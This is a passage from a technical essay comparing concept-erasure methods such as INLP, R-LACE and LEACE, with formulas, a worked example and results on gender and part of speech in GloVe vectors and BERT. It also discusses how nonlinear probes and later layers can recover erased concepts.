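Mean projection is an orthogonal projection, so it moves each activation to the nearest point of the space that remains. It seems natural that this would also be the smallest edit that guards the concept. But guardedness only requires an eraser to send the mean differences to zero. It doesn't require the activations to land at right angles to them, and Belrose and colleagues use this freedom to make the edit smaller:

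$$r(x) = x - S^{-1} P_{S\Sigma_{XZ}}\, S\,\big(x - \mathbb{E}[X]\big), \qquad S = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}.$$

$\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $P_{S\Sigma_{XZ}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $S\Sigma_{XZ}$. From right to left, the formula works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean activation and multiply by $S$. This "whitens" the activations, so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
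2. Keep only the part that lies along directions correlated with the label.
3. Multiply by $S^{-1}$ to undo the whitening. (If some directions don't vary at all, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.)
4. Subtract the result from the original activation.

For a yes-or-no concept, this simplifies a great deal. Let $\beta = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta$, which is, up to scale, the weight vector of the best least-squares probe. Every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is a multiple of $\delta$, and $S^2 = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}$, so the formula becomes

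$$r(x) = x - \frac{\beta \cdot (x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{\beta \cdot \delta}\,\delta.$$

LEACE computes the best probe's score for an activation, then moves the activation along the mean difference until its score equals the average score. Mean projection moves activations in the same direction but by a different amount. INLP's first round, if it uses a least-squares probe, moves them along $\beta$ instead. When the activations average to zero, this round moves them onto the same plane as LEACE does.

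An example from Belrose and colleagues shows how an oblique projection can change activations less than an orthogonal one. Let the first number of an activation be $+1$ or $-1$ at random, let the label independently be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the second number be their sum. Only the second number's mean depends on the label, so an orthogonal projection sets that number to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second number with a copy of the first, the best estimate of it that doesn't use the label, which gives a mean squared change of 1.

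LEACE's oblique projection can also make activations longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of some language models, the activations at certain layers grew without limit. To prevent this, they mixed LEACE's matrix with just enough of SAL's to keep the total variance from rising. The mixture still guards the concept, because any weighted average of two matrices that send $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero also sends it to zero.

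If the true label of every input is available when the eraser runs, Belrose and colleagues' Oracle LEACE can make an even smaller edit. For a concept with labelled classes, it shifts all the points in a class by the same vector, which moves the class mean to the overall mean and keeps the arrangement of points within the class unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose that each activation consists of two numbers and that nouns and verbs are equally common. Nouns have mean $(0.5, 0.5)$ and verbs have mean $(-0.5, -0.5)$. Within each class, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

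The difference between the means is $\delta = (1, 1)$. The differences between the classes add a little to the spread, so the covariance matrix of all the activations together is

$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best linear probe has weights proportional to $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta$, and so to $(1, 0.25)$. It gives the second number less weight because that number is noisier. Along the probe's direction, the class means are about 1.12 standard deviations apart, so the probe is right 71% of the time.

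INLP's first round projects out $(1, 0.25)$. The points now lie on a line in the direction $(-1, 4)$, where the class means are still 0.73 apart and the standard deviation is 1.96, so a refit probe is right about 57% of the time. Since this is above chance, INLP runs a second round, which removes the one remaining direction and, with it, both the concept and everything else in the activations.

Projecting out $(1, 1)$ guards the concept in one step. The means coincide, and because both classes had the same spread, their distributions are now identical. The mean squared change is 3.0. LEACE achieves the same with a change of 2.1:

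$$r(x) = x - (0.8\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2)\,(1, 1).$$

| Edit | Direction of movement | Best linear accuracy afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 71% | 0 |
| INLP, one round | (1, 0.25) | 57% | 1.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | everything goes to (0, 0) | 50% | 5.5 |
| Mean projection | (1, 1) | 50% | 3.0 |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | 50% | 2.1 |

R-LACE with $k = 1$ must give the same result as mean projection here, provided its search succeeds. A predictor with zero weights outputs 50% for every input, so no projection can raise the best predictor's loss above that of a constant. Projecting out $(1, 1)$ reaches this ceiling because it makes the class means equal. Projecting out any other single direction leaves part of the mean difference in place, and by the theorem on linear guardedness, some linear predictor can then beat the constant. The argument holds for any yes-or-no concept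 in any number of dimensions, as long as the class means differ to begin with. In such cases, the direction that R-LACE searches for can be computed directly by subtracting one class mean from the other.

Mean projection and LEACE also leave the same information behind. Mean projection turns the activation into $(x_1 - x_2)$ times $(0.5, -0.5)$, and LEACE turns it into $(x_1 - x_2)$ times $(0.2, -0.8)$. Only $x_1 - x_2$ can be recovered from either result, so a refit probe can do equally well on both.

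If two linear erasers delete the same directions, an invertible linear map turns the output of one into the output of the other. The best linear probe therefore has the same accuracy after full-rank SAL, mean projection and LEACE if all three are fit on the same data. But the three edits affect the later layers differently, because those layers' weights stay fixed.

### Why INLP removes more than it needs to

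The example shows a general problem. In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP doesn't find the smallest set of directions when its probe is a least-squares regression. The best regression weights are

$$(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

while the direction that must go is $X^\top y$. The factor $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ makes the probe favour directions with little noise. That improves its predictions, but the direction it uses is then generally no longer the one that separates the means. The two coincide if the activations vary equally in all directions. In the example they are 31 degrees apart.

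INLP's problem is how it picks each direction, rather than the loop itself. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that the same loop finds an optimal set of directions if each round picks the one with the largest covariance with the label, instead of the best predictor's direction. *Null It Out* had compared INLP with partial least squares, an older method that chooses directions by covariance, and called the older method less suited to classification. It may well be worse for classification, but the covariance direction is the right one for linear erasure.

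We can work out how many rounds INLP needs for a binary concept whose two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The first probe's weights are $w_1 = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the class means. After the first projection, the second probe's weights $w_2$ must satisfy $\Sigma w_2 = \delta + c\,w_1$ for some number $c$, so $w_2$ is a linear combination of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ and $\Sigma^{-2}\delta$. The third round adds $\Sigma^{-3}\delta$, and so on.

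INLP achieves exact guardedness only once some combination of these vectors equals $\delta$. This takes one round for each distinct variance among the principal directions (the uncorrelated axes of the data) along which the means differ. The example has two distinct variances, so INLP deletes the whole plane. In a real layer, hardly any two variances are exactly equal, and the means probably differ at least slightly along every axis. If so, INLP would have to delete the entire layer to achieve exact guardedness. But the remaining difference between the means shrinks along the way, so a refit probe's accuracy can get close to chance much sooner.

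Haghighatkhah and colleagues identify a further problem when the probe is a support vector machine, the kind that Ravfogel and colleagues mainly used for INLP. If the classes are separable, this probe finds the widest gap between them, so its direction depends only on the points at the edge of each class, which are usually a minority of the data. Projecting out this direction guarantees that no linear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly, but the best one could make only a single mistake. In one of their illustrations, two datasets have the same outline and therefore the same probe direction. Removing that direction works well for the dataset whose points are spread evenly, but in the other, where the points are bunched unevenly, another linear classifier still separates the classes fairly well.

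### Gender in word vectors

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of 300 numbers. They used 7,500 male-associated words, 7,500 female-associated words and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier could initially tell the male words from the female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing.

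Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment and report that INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds, while mean projection needed one. A linear probe's accuracy was 34.9% after INLP and 34.1% after mean projection, both consistent with random guessing among the three groups of words. For three groups, mean projection removes two directions, while each round of INLP can remove three.

In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues dropped the neutral words and compared the methods by the number of directions removed. R-LACE brought accuracy down to almost 50% by removing a single direction, while accuracy was still above chance after INLP had removed 20. They also tried an earlier method that finds the main directions among the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she". Removing up to ten of these directions did not significantly change accuracy.

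*Null It Out* concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in these vectors, while Ravfogel and colleagues present the R-LACE result as evidence that one is enough. Removing one direction is enough to guard any yes-or-no concept linearly, in any data, so the R-LACE result tells us little about how word vectors encode gender. Similarly, the number of rounds INLP needs depends on how unequal the variances are, as well as on the concept.

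### Gender in BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues ran a test on BERT using short biographies labeled with gender and profession. They took one activation per biography from BERT's last layer, reduced it to 300 dimensions, and measured how well a refit linear probe could predict gender. They did this for the original BERT and for versions fine-tuned to predict profession.

| Erasure | Gender accuracy, original BERT | Gender accuracy, fine-tuned BERT |
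|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 96.9% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 53.0% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 54.6% |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| Always guessing the majority | 53.5% | 53.5% |

Removing INLP's first direction from the original BERT hardly changes a refit probe's accuracy, while removing R-LACE's direction reduces it to the majority rate. The probe's direction and the mean difference must therefore be much further apart here than in the worked example. After 100 directions, the probe's accuracy is about the same for both methods, so the final accuracy alone would not reveal the difference between them.

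The same experiment shows that a concept can still be recoverable when a fixed probe fails to predict it. Ravfogel and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT while training it to stop a classifier from predicting gender. By the end, that classifier's accuracy was below 55%, which researchers commonly take as success, but newly trained probes predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy.

Belrose and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on the biographies that included LEACE and had INLP and R-LACE remove between 1 and 100 directions. Only LEACE reduced the probe's accuracy to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, as we would expect if it aims for the right direction but its search stops slightly short, while INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster.

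Ravfogel and colleagues also applied R-LACE to the raw pixels of small face photographs (2,500 numbers per image), where its edits are easier to picture. For each of six attributes, including glasses, smiles and beards, removing one direction brought the accuracy of linear classifiers to within one percentage point of the majority rate. The edit for glasses added something like a pair of sunglasses to every face, which made faces with and without glasses harder to tell apart without removing anything from the picture.

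### Part of speech in BERT

Part of speech is a harder test for INLP because it has many classes. Belrose and colleagues ran INLP on BERT for 20 rounds, which removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE. After INLP, a linear probe still predicted part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common class would.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues refitted linear probes after each kind of erasure for three concepts: a word's grammatical relation to the rest of the sentence (such as subject or object), its fine-grained part of speech and its coarse part of speech. The percentages below are for BERT run on sentences with no words masked.

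| | Grammatical relation (41 classes) | Fine part of speech (45 classes) | Coarse part of speech (12 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 76.8 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| INLP | 9.7 | 10.8 | 33.9 |
| Mean projection | 14.3 | 16.7 | 24.1 |
| LEACE | 14.3 | 16.3 | 25.9 |
| Always guessing the majority | 11.4 | 13.2 | 31.8 |

All three methods remove most of what a linear probe could use. After LEACE erases grammatical relations, the probe scores 2.9 points above the majority rate, down from more than 60. INLP appears to do best on two of the three concepts and worst on the other.

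The number of directions removed helps explain the third. For coarse part of speech, INLP removed 240 directions, in 20 rounds of 12. The limit was 20 rounds, so the loop probably stopped while the probe's accuracy was still above the majority rate. For grammatical relations, it removed 779 directions, in 19 rounds of 41. The layer has only 768 dimensions, so many of these directions must have overlapped, and a low probe score after so many removals is unsurprising.

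After LEACE or mean projection, the probe's accuracy is still about three points above the majority rate for two of the concepts. This is consistent with the methods' guarantee of perfect guarding, which doesn't cover accuracy and holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser.

Sampling error could also contribute if Dobrzeniecka and colleagues scored the probe on new sentences, but the effect should be small for common tags with about 1.1 million training tokens. The AUROC from this leakage would be at most about 0.52 for a tag that covers 13% of tokens, according to He and colleagues' formula.

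The way the probe was trained may matter more. For coarse part of speech, a probe that had learned only the base rates would always predict the most common tag and score about 32%, the majority rate. The probes after LEACE and mean projection scored six to eight points below that, so they were not always predicting the most common tag.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used scikit-learn's linear classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent. By default, it learns a separate yes-or-no score for each tag and uses hinge loss. On perfectly guarded activations, the best score for any tag that covers less than half of the words is $-1$ for every word. Every tag then has the same score, so which tag the probe predicts depends on small accidents of training. If Dobrzeniecka and colleagues kept the default settings, there is no particular reason to expect the probe's accuracy to match the majority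 rate, and a difference of a few points in either direction means little.

A fairer check would be to train a probe with cross-entropy until it converges, then compare its loss on the data used to fit the eraser with the loss from predicting the base rates. For LEACE and mean projection, the two losses should be equal up to rounding. A larger gap would point to a fault in the eraser or in the probe's training. The same comparison on new sentences would measure the sampling error.

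Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tested BERT with the target words hidden, but the LEACE columns in those results are probably misprinted in reverse order. Before erasure, the accuracies for the three concepts are 83.9%, 77.9% and 72.4% in the LEACE results, and 72.9%, 77.8% and 84.4% in the other results. As printed, LEACE looks much worse than mean projection on grammatical relations, with a probe accuracy of 25.7% against 15.4%. If we switch the columns back, the probe scores 16.1%, 16.1% and 25.7% after LEACE, and 15.4%, 15.9% and 25.7% after mean projection. We should see scores this close if the two methods delete the same directions.

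## What can nonlinear probes and later layers still recover?

After R-LACE or LEACE, a refit linear probe does little better than guessing, but a small neural network trained on the erased activations often recovers the concept almost as well as before erasure. The model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they might recover it too, although their weights are fixed and were not trained to do so.

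### Nonlinear probes after a linear erasure

Researchers have tested all three methods on gender in GloVe word vectors. In *Null It Out*, a neural network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP reduced a linear probe to chance. In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues tried a similar network and a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which classifies a word by its distance from training examples. Both still scored above 90% after R-LACE.

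In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) ran small neural networks on activations after LEACE had erased a concept from them. They used GloVe vectors, the biographies labelled with gender and profession, and DIAL, a collection of tweets labelled with sentiment (happy or sad) and dialect (African-American English or Standard American English). The dataset uses dialect as a stand-in for race.

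| Data and concept | Eraser | Nonlinear probe | Accuracy after erasure | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, gender | INLP | network, one hidden layer | 85.0% | 50% |
| GloVe, gender | R-LACE | network, one hidden layer; RBF support vector machine | above 90% | 50% |
| GloVe, gender | LEACE | small network | 96.3% | 50% |
| GloVe, gender with neutral words | LEACE | small network | 81.1% | 33.3% |
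| Biographies, gender | LEACE | small network | 98.6% | 53.5% |
| Tweets, dialect | LEACE | small network | 84.5% | 50% |

Before the erasure, the networks scored 100% on both versions of the GloVe task, 99.4% on the biographies and 88.0% on the tweets. LEACE therefore lowered a nonlinear probe's score on the biographies by less than one percentage point.

INLP's lower figure doesn't show that INLP is the better method. INLP removed at least 35 of the 300 directions in GloVe, while LEACE removed two, and the experiments used different word lists and probes.

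If the two classes had been Gaussian with the same covariance, deleting the difference between their means would have left nothing for any probe to find. The classes must therefore also differ in spread or shape. These remaining differences aren't hard to learn. Saillenfest and Lemberger report description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations and trains a probe along the way. It is lower when the concept is easier to extract. For gender in the biographies, the description length was 2.7 kilobits before erasure, 15.7 after LEACE and more than 190 after the strongest nonlinear erasers.

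### Erasing with one kernel and probing with another

One possible remedy is to give the eraser nonlinear features too. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) did this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* using kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two activations. A kernel classifier is a linear classifier on an expanded list of features. For example, if an activation has two numbers, a quadratic kernel adds their squares and their product to the list.

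They used R-LACE's minimax game to remove one direction from the expanded features. The rest of a system takes ordinary activations as input, so they then trained a neural network to produce an activation whose expanded features matched those left after erasure.

Kernel erasure of gender from GloVe embeddings worked moderately well against a probe with exactly the same kernel as the eraser. The probe's accuracy fell from above 99% to an average of 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for RBF kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels, where chance is about 50%. But when the probe's kernel had different settings from the eraser's, accuracy was 98% for polynomial kernels and 96% for RBF kernels. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% after all seven kinds of eraser, including the linear one and two that combined several kernels.

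An eraser of this kind equalises the class averages of one set of nonlinear features. Other functions of the activation can still differ between the classes, just as a cubic can separate classes with equal means and variances. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether any single kernel captures gender completely and concluded that none of theirs did. The method may partly explain this result, since it removed only one direction, approximated the expanded features with 1,024 numbers and relied on a learned map back to the original space.

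### When a nonlinear probe fails

A nonlinear probe can also miss a concept that is still in the activations, because the probe is hard to train. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe a case in which neural-network probes were at chance after an attempted erasure while an RBF support vector machine reached about 80%. When they compressed the erased activations to fewer dimensions and retrained the neural networks, the networks did as well as the support vector machine.

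For this reason they report the best score from ten probes, made up of three training runs of a neural network with two hidden layers and seven settings of the support vector machine. They also check whether a large network can memorise the training labels, because failure to memorise them is better evidence that the classes overlap. After the best of the earlier erasers was applied to activations from an unmodified BERT, the best of the ten probes still scored 8 to 12 points above chance, depending on the dataset. INLP was among the erasers they compared, so it did no better.

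Linear erasure can raise a nonlinear probe's score. In a September 2026 experiment on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, nonlinear recoverability rose from 0.581 to 0.827 after linear erasure.

A nonlinear probe can score higher after erasure than before. Erasure is a fixed function of the activation, so it can't add information about the concept, but it can make the remaining information easier for a probe to find. Suppose the first number of an activation varies over thousands of units and is slightly higher on average for nouns, while the second number is $\pm 1$ for nouns and $\pm 3$ for verbs. A probe that copies the label of the nearest of a hundred training words will do poorly, because nearly all of the distance between words comes from the first number. LEACE deletes the first number, since only its mean differs between the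 classes. The nearest training word then has the same second number, so the probe is right every time.

The score can also rise if the erasure method uses each input's true label, as Oracle LEACE does. Suppose every activation is a whole number, with an average of 4.6 for nouns and 4.4 for verbs, and the two classes are equally common. Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from every noun and adds 0.1 to every verb. Both means are now 4.5, but nouns have values such as 3.9 and verbs have values such as 4.1, so the decimal reveals the class. Here the eraser has added information, because the label was one of its inputs. Either mechanism could produce a rise like the one on SNLI.

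### What a single classifier can recover

The layers after an erasure are usually less flexible than a nonlinear probe trained to recover the concept. In the simplest case, the erasure is followed by a single linear classifier that predicts something other than the concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* has a reassuring result for this case when the classifier chooses between two answers, but a worrying one when it chooses among more.

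The proof of the two-answer result is short. Suppose nouns and verbs are equally common, and a classifier answers "yes" whenever a linear score is positive. We can reuse it as a probe for part of speech by guessing "noun" whenever it answers "yes". The accuracy of this probe is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{noun}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{verb})\Big].$$

If no linear classifier beats guessing by more than $\varepsilon$, the difference in brackets is at most $2\varepsilon$. The classifier's predictions therefore give very little information about part of speech when $\varepsilon$ is small.

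But this result relies on the accuracy-based definition of guardedness, which LEACE does not guarantee. In the four-quadrant layout, nouns are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and verbs are at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The class means are equal, but a classifier that outputs "yes" when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ says "yes" to half of the nouns and none of the verbs. As a probe it is right 75% of the time, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.25 here and the theorem gives only a weak guarantee.

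If the accuracy condition holds with $\varepsilon = 0$ and the classes are equally common, no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell nouns from verbs. Every linear threshold must have the same share of nouns as of verbs on its positive side, so every linear score has the same distribution in both classes. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the two classes then have identical distributions. In practice we can only hope for a small $\varepsilon$, which leaves some room for nonlinear recovery.

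With more than two answers, a linear classifier can leak far more, as the softmax with one label per quadrant did earlier. The weights don't have to be large and can, for example, equal the corners, with $(1,1)$ for label A, $(-1,-1)$ for B, $(1,-1)$ for C and $(-1,1)$ for D. For the noun at $(1,1)$, the scores are then 2, −2, 0 and 0. Raising $e$ to the power of each score gives 7.39, 0.14, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives the first row below.

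| Word | A | B | C | D | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun at (1, 1) | 0.776 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.79 |
| Noun at (−1, −1) | 0.014 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.79 |
| Verb at (1, −1) | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.776 | 0.014 | 0.21 |
| Verb at (−1, 1) | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.014 | 0.776 | 0.21 |

The average score of label A is 0 for both nouns and verbs, as linear guardedness requires. Its average probability is 0.395 for nouns but 0.105 for verbs, because a high score raises the exponential more than a low score reduces it. The most probable label alone identifies the part of speech, since it is always A or B for a noun and C or D for a verb.

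In the R-LACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues advise feeding linearly erased activations only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a neural network. The softmax example shows that this advice isn't always safe. The last layer of a language model is a softmax over tens of thousands of words and word pieces, so it has many more labels to separate the quadrants with. The example proves only that the layer's weights could be arranged to do this, not that they are in any given model.

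### How later layers can rebuild the concept

If the erasure happens earlier in the network, several nonlinear layers follow it. A common kind of unit in such a layer, called a ReLU, computes a linear score and outputs it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two of these units undo the erasure in the four-quadrant example:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\ -x_1 - x_2 - 1).$$

For the noun at $(1,1)$, $u_1$ is 1 and $u_2$ is 0. For the other noun, $u_1$ is 0 and $u_2$ is 1, and for both verbs they are both 0. The sum $u_1 + u_2$ is 1 for nouns and 0 for verbs, so a linear probe on this layer is always right.

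The weights don't need to be chosen so carefully. A unit that computes $\max(0,\ 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2)$ outputs 1.4 for one noun and 0 for the other, averaging 0.7. For the verbs it outputs 0.2 and 0, averaging 0.1. Any unit with nonzero weights on both numbers brings back some difference between the class means.

Many networks also rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer, and this can have the same effect. Suppose an erased activation is a single number, which is $+2$ for a third of the nouns and $-1$ for the rest, with the signs reversed for verbs. Both means are zero. Rescaling every number to length one keeps only its sign, so the means become $-1/3$ for nouns and $+1/3$ for verbs.

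Elazar and colleagues tested for this recovery in BERT by erasing a concept at one layer with INLP and training probes on the layers above it. For coarse part of speech on sentences with no masked words, erasing at early layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 5.7 to 12.7 points, while erasing at later layers lowered it by 16.6 to 46.4 points. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured a gap of about 60 points between the original accuracy and the majority rate for the same concept, so even the largest of these drops appears to leave some part-of-speech information recoverable.

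INLP may have left some linear information at the erased layer, and the network can also get a word's part of speech from other places. We therefore can't attribute all of this recovery to nonlinear layers converting nonlinearly encoded information back into a linear form.

Later layers can recover an erased concept from the rest of the sentence. If a researcher erases part of speech only from the activation for "run" in "the run was long", the activation for "the" is unchanged. Attention copies information between token positions, so later layers can still use "the" to identify "run" as a noun. Erasing part of speech at every position makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, because the word "the" can still be identified from its activation without a part-of-speech label.

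Part of speech can also be recovered from the identity of the word. "Of" is always a preposition, so an activation that still identifies the word "of" also determines its part of speech. An ideal eraser for part of speech would have to preserve word identity, since that is a different property, but word identity provides nearly everything needed to recover the part of speech. This may be why erasing it in BERT's early layers had so little effect. Those layers are close to the input words, and more layers remain after them to recover the part of speech. Some researchers respond by erasing the concept at every layer.

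### Does the network use what is left?

Whether the network's fixed weights pick up the residue is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

Elazar and colleagues' results are the best evidence that later layers can recover an erased concept. They erased part of speech at one layer and left the weights of the following layers unchanged, yet part of speech was still linearly readable, or had become so again, at a later layer. This shows that the information was available to later layers in that form, but not that those layers relied on it.

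Classifiers trained for another purpose also make some use of the residue. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained neural networks to predict the tweets' sentiment. With the original activations, the networks labelled tweets in one dialect as happy about 13 points more often than tweets in the other, although sentiment and dialect were unrelated in the data. After LEACE the difference was still about 8.5 points, compared with 2 or 3 for two nonlinear erasers. However, these networks learned their weights after the erasure, so they could adapt to it, unlike the later layers in an amnesic test.

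On the other hand, networks seem to store many features along straight directions, and every unit begins by computing a linear score. Linear erasure gives that score the same average in both classes. The scores in the toy examples still had very different distributions, but those activations contained only one or two numbers, while a unit in a real layer adds up hundreds. If these numbers are only loosely related, their sum will be close to a bell curve with the same mean in each class, so the classes can differ only in spread. A ReLU that receives bell-shaped scores with mean zero outputs about 0.4 times their standard deviation on average. If the standard deviation is 1.0 for nouns and 1.1 for verbs, the averages after the ReLU differ by only about 0.04. A probe could combine such small differences across hundreds of units, even if no single unit has much effect on the network.

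Jiang's small networks fit this picture. They lost most of their accuracy above chance once INLP had removed enough directions, although INLP offers no protection against nonlinear recovery. If their later layers had been good at exploiting a nonlinear residue, they should have held up better. (INLP removed more than half of the layer in most cases, so there may not have been much residue left to exploit.)

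*Kernelized Concept Erasure* provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. Ravfogel and colleagues ran a standard association test, which checks whether the names of sciences lie closer to male first names and the names of arts closer to female ones. The association fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every eraser they used, including the linear one, but a neural network could still recover gender with 97% accuracy in every case. So a measure based on average similarity can change a lot while the concept remains almost fully recoverable. If a network uses gender in a similarly simple way, linear erasure may remove most of the information it uses. However, the association test does not involve a network, and a measure based on averages is the kind we would expect a linear eraser to affect.

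I don't think a high nonlinear probe score after linear erasure shows whether the network itself recovers the concept. It shows that the concept can still be computed from the activations, and Elazar and colleagues' experiment suggests that BERT's later layers sometimes compute it with their weights fixed. How often this happens probably depends on the concept and the layer, and the only way to find out is to examine the later activations of the particular network.

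### What nonlinear erasure costs

Several erasure methods now come close to defeating nonlinear probes as well as linear ones, but they tend to remove much more than LEACE does.

Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection after which the classes have the same distribution, not just the same mean. It measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy. Given a similarity function $k$ that is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 with distance, this is

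$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(n, n')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v, v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(n, v)],$$

where $n$ and $n'$ are random nouns and $v$ and $v'$ random verbs. If the classes have the same distribution, two words of the same class are on average no more alike than two of different classes, and the result is zero. The method handles strong linear signals poorly by itself, so the better version applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first. The researcher chooses how many directions to keep.

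The table shows the results for the biographies, whose BERT activations have 768 numbers each. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train a neural network to transform the activations. All accuracies come from small neural networks trained after the erasure.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEACE | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 350 directions | 67.4% | 72.7% |
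| LEOPARD, keeping 150 directions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 directions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Chance | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEACE removes one direction, while LEOPARD has to remove 618 before a probe's accuracy on gender is within three points of chance. In GloVe, LEOPARD has to remove 175 of 300 directions to bring a probe's accuracy down to 51.8%. A projection can only keep or delete a whole direction, so when the classes differ in how several numbers combine, it has to delete numbers that don't distinguish the classes individually. These counts therefore don't show that gender occupies that many directions.

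Task accuracy fell much less for the tweets. FaRM and KRaM both reduced dialect accuracy from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. This is probably because this version of the dataset contains equal numbers of happy and sad tweets in each dialect, while gender and profession are associated in the biographies. An eraser that makes activations independent of gender must also remove the information about profession that comes from this association.

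Akbari and colleagues tested this explanation. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small encoders to minimise the statistical dependence between the activations and the concept while retaining other information. When they erased dialect from the activations for a balanced set of tweets until their probes scored 55%, sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. They then skewed the data so that 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Erasing dialect to the same degree reduced sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%.

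The trade-off between erasing gender and preserving profession accuracy also depends on the network. On activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter language model, Obliviator reduced gender prediction on the biographies to chance with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily an inherent link between gender and profession in the world. That may be right, but the result depended on giving Obliviator the profession labels so that it could preserve them. An eraser trained to protect the behaviour under study would bias an amnesic test.

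These successes don't refute Belrose and colleagues' conjecture that general nonlinear erasure is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, because another probe might still recover the concept even when ten score low.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, do offer a guarantee, but it rests on assumptions of just this kind. They suppose that an activation $X$ is built from the concept $C$ and a separate part $U$ that contains everything else, that $C$ and $U$ are independent, and that $X$ determines both. An encoder turns $X$ into an erased version $Z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $X$ from $Z$ and the true concept. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the dependence between $Z$ and $C$. If $Z$ is exactly independent of $C$ and the reconstruction is perfect, then

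$$I(X;Z) = I(X,C;Z) = I(C;Z) + I(X;Z \mid C) = H(X \mid C).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, how much one variable reveals about another, and $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty. The first step holds because $X$ determines $C$. The final result follows because $I(C;Z)$ is zero and $Z$ and $C$ together determine $X$. Any representation independent of the concept can retain at most $H(X \mid C)$, so this one loses as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, the loss is at most one bit.

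That trade-off is far better than the results on the biographies suggest, but ordinary training on a finite sample may not meet either condition. The independence of $C$ and $U$ is also doubtful for language, since different parts of speech tend to occur with different topics and neighbouring words. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an idealisation, and report that small departures from it did only a little harm in a simulation. They also report a better trade-off on the biographies than Obliviator's, without using profession labels.

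Even a perfect nonlinear eraser may be of little use for amnesic probing if the original network can't use its output. Obliviator produces a new and usually shorter vector, and Simai and colleagues' encoder uses its own internal format. A new classifier can be trained on these outputs, but the original network's frozen layers can't process them correctly. LEOPARD's output can go straight back into the network, but its projection deletes hundreds of directions that those layers may need for other computations.

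## How much other information does each method destroy?

Erasing a concept can destroy other information for two reasons. The method may delete some directions unnecessarily, which a better method would avoid. Or the target may be correlated with another concept, as part of speech is with topic, so that the activations encode both along overlapping directions. In that case, every eraser that achieves linear guardedness also removes some information about the other concept.

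### Counting directions

To erase part of speech from a BERT layer, INLP deleted 360 dimensions, or 47% of the layer, while LEACE needed to delete only 17. INLP therefore also removed any other information that the extra 343 dimensions carried.

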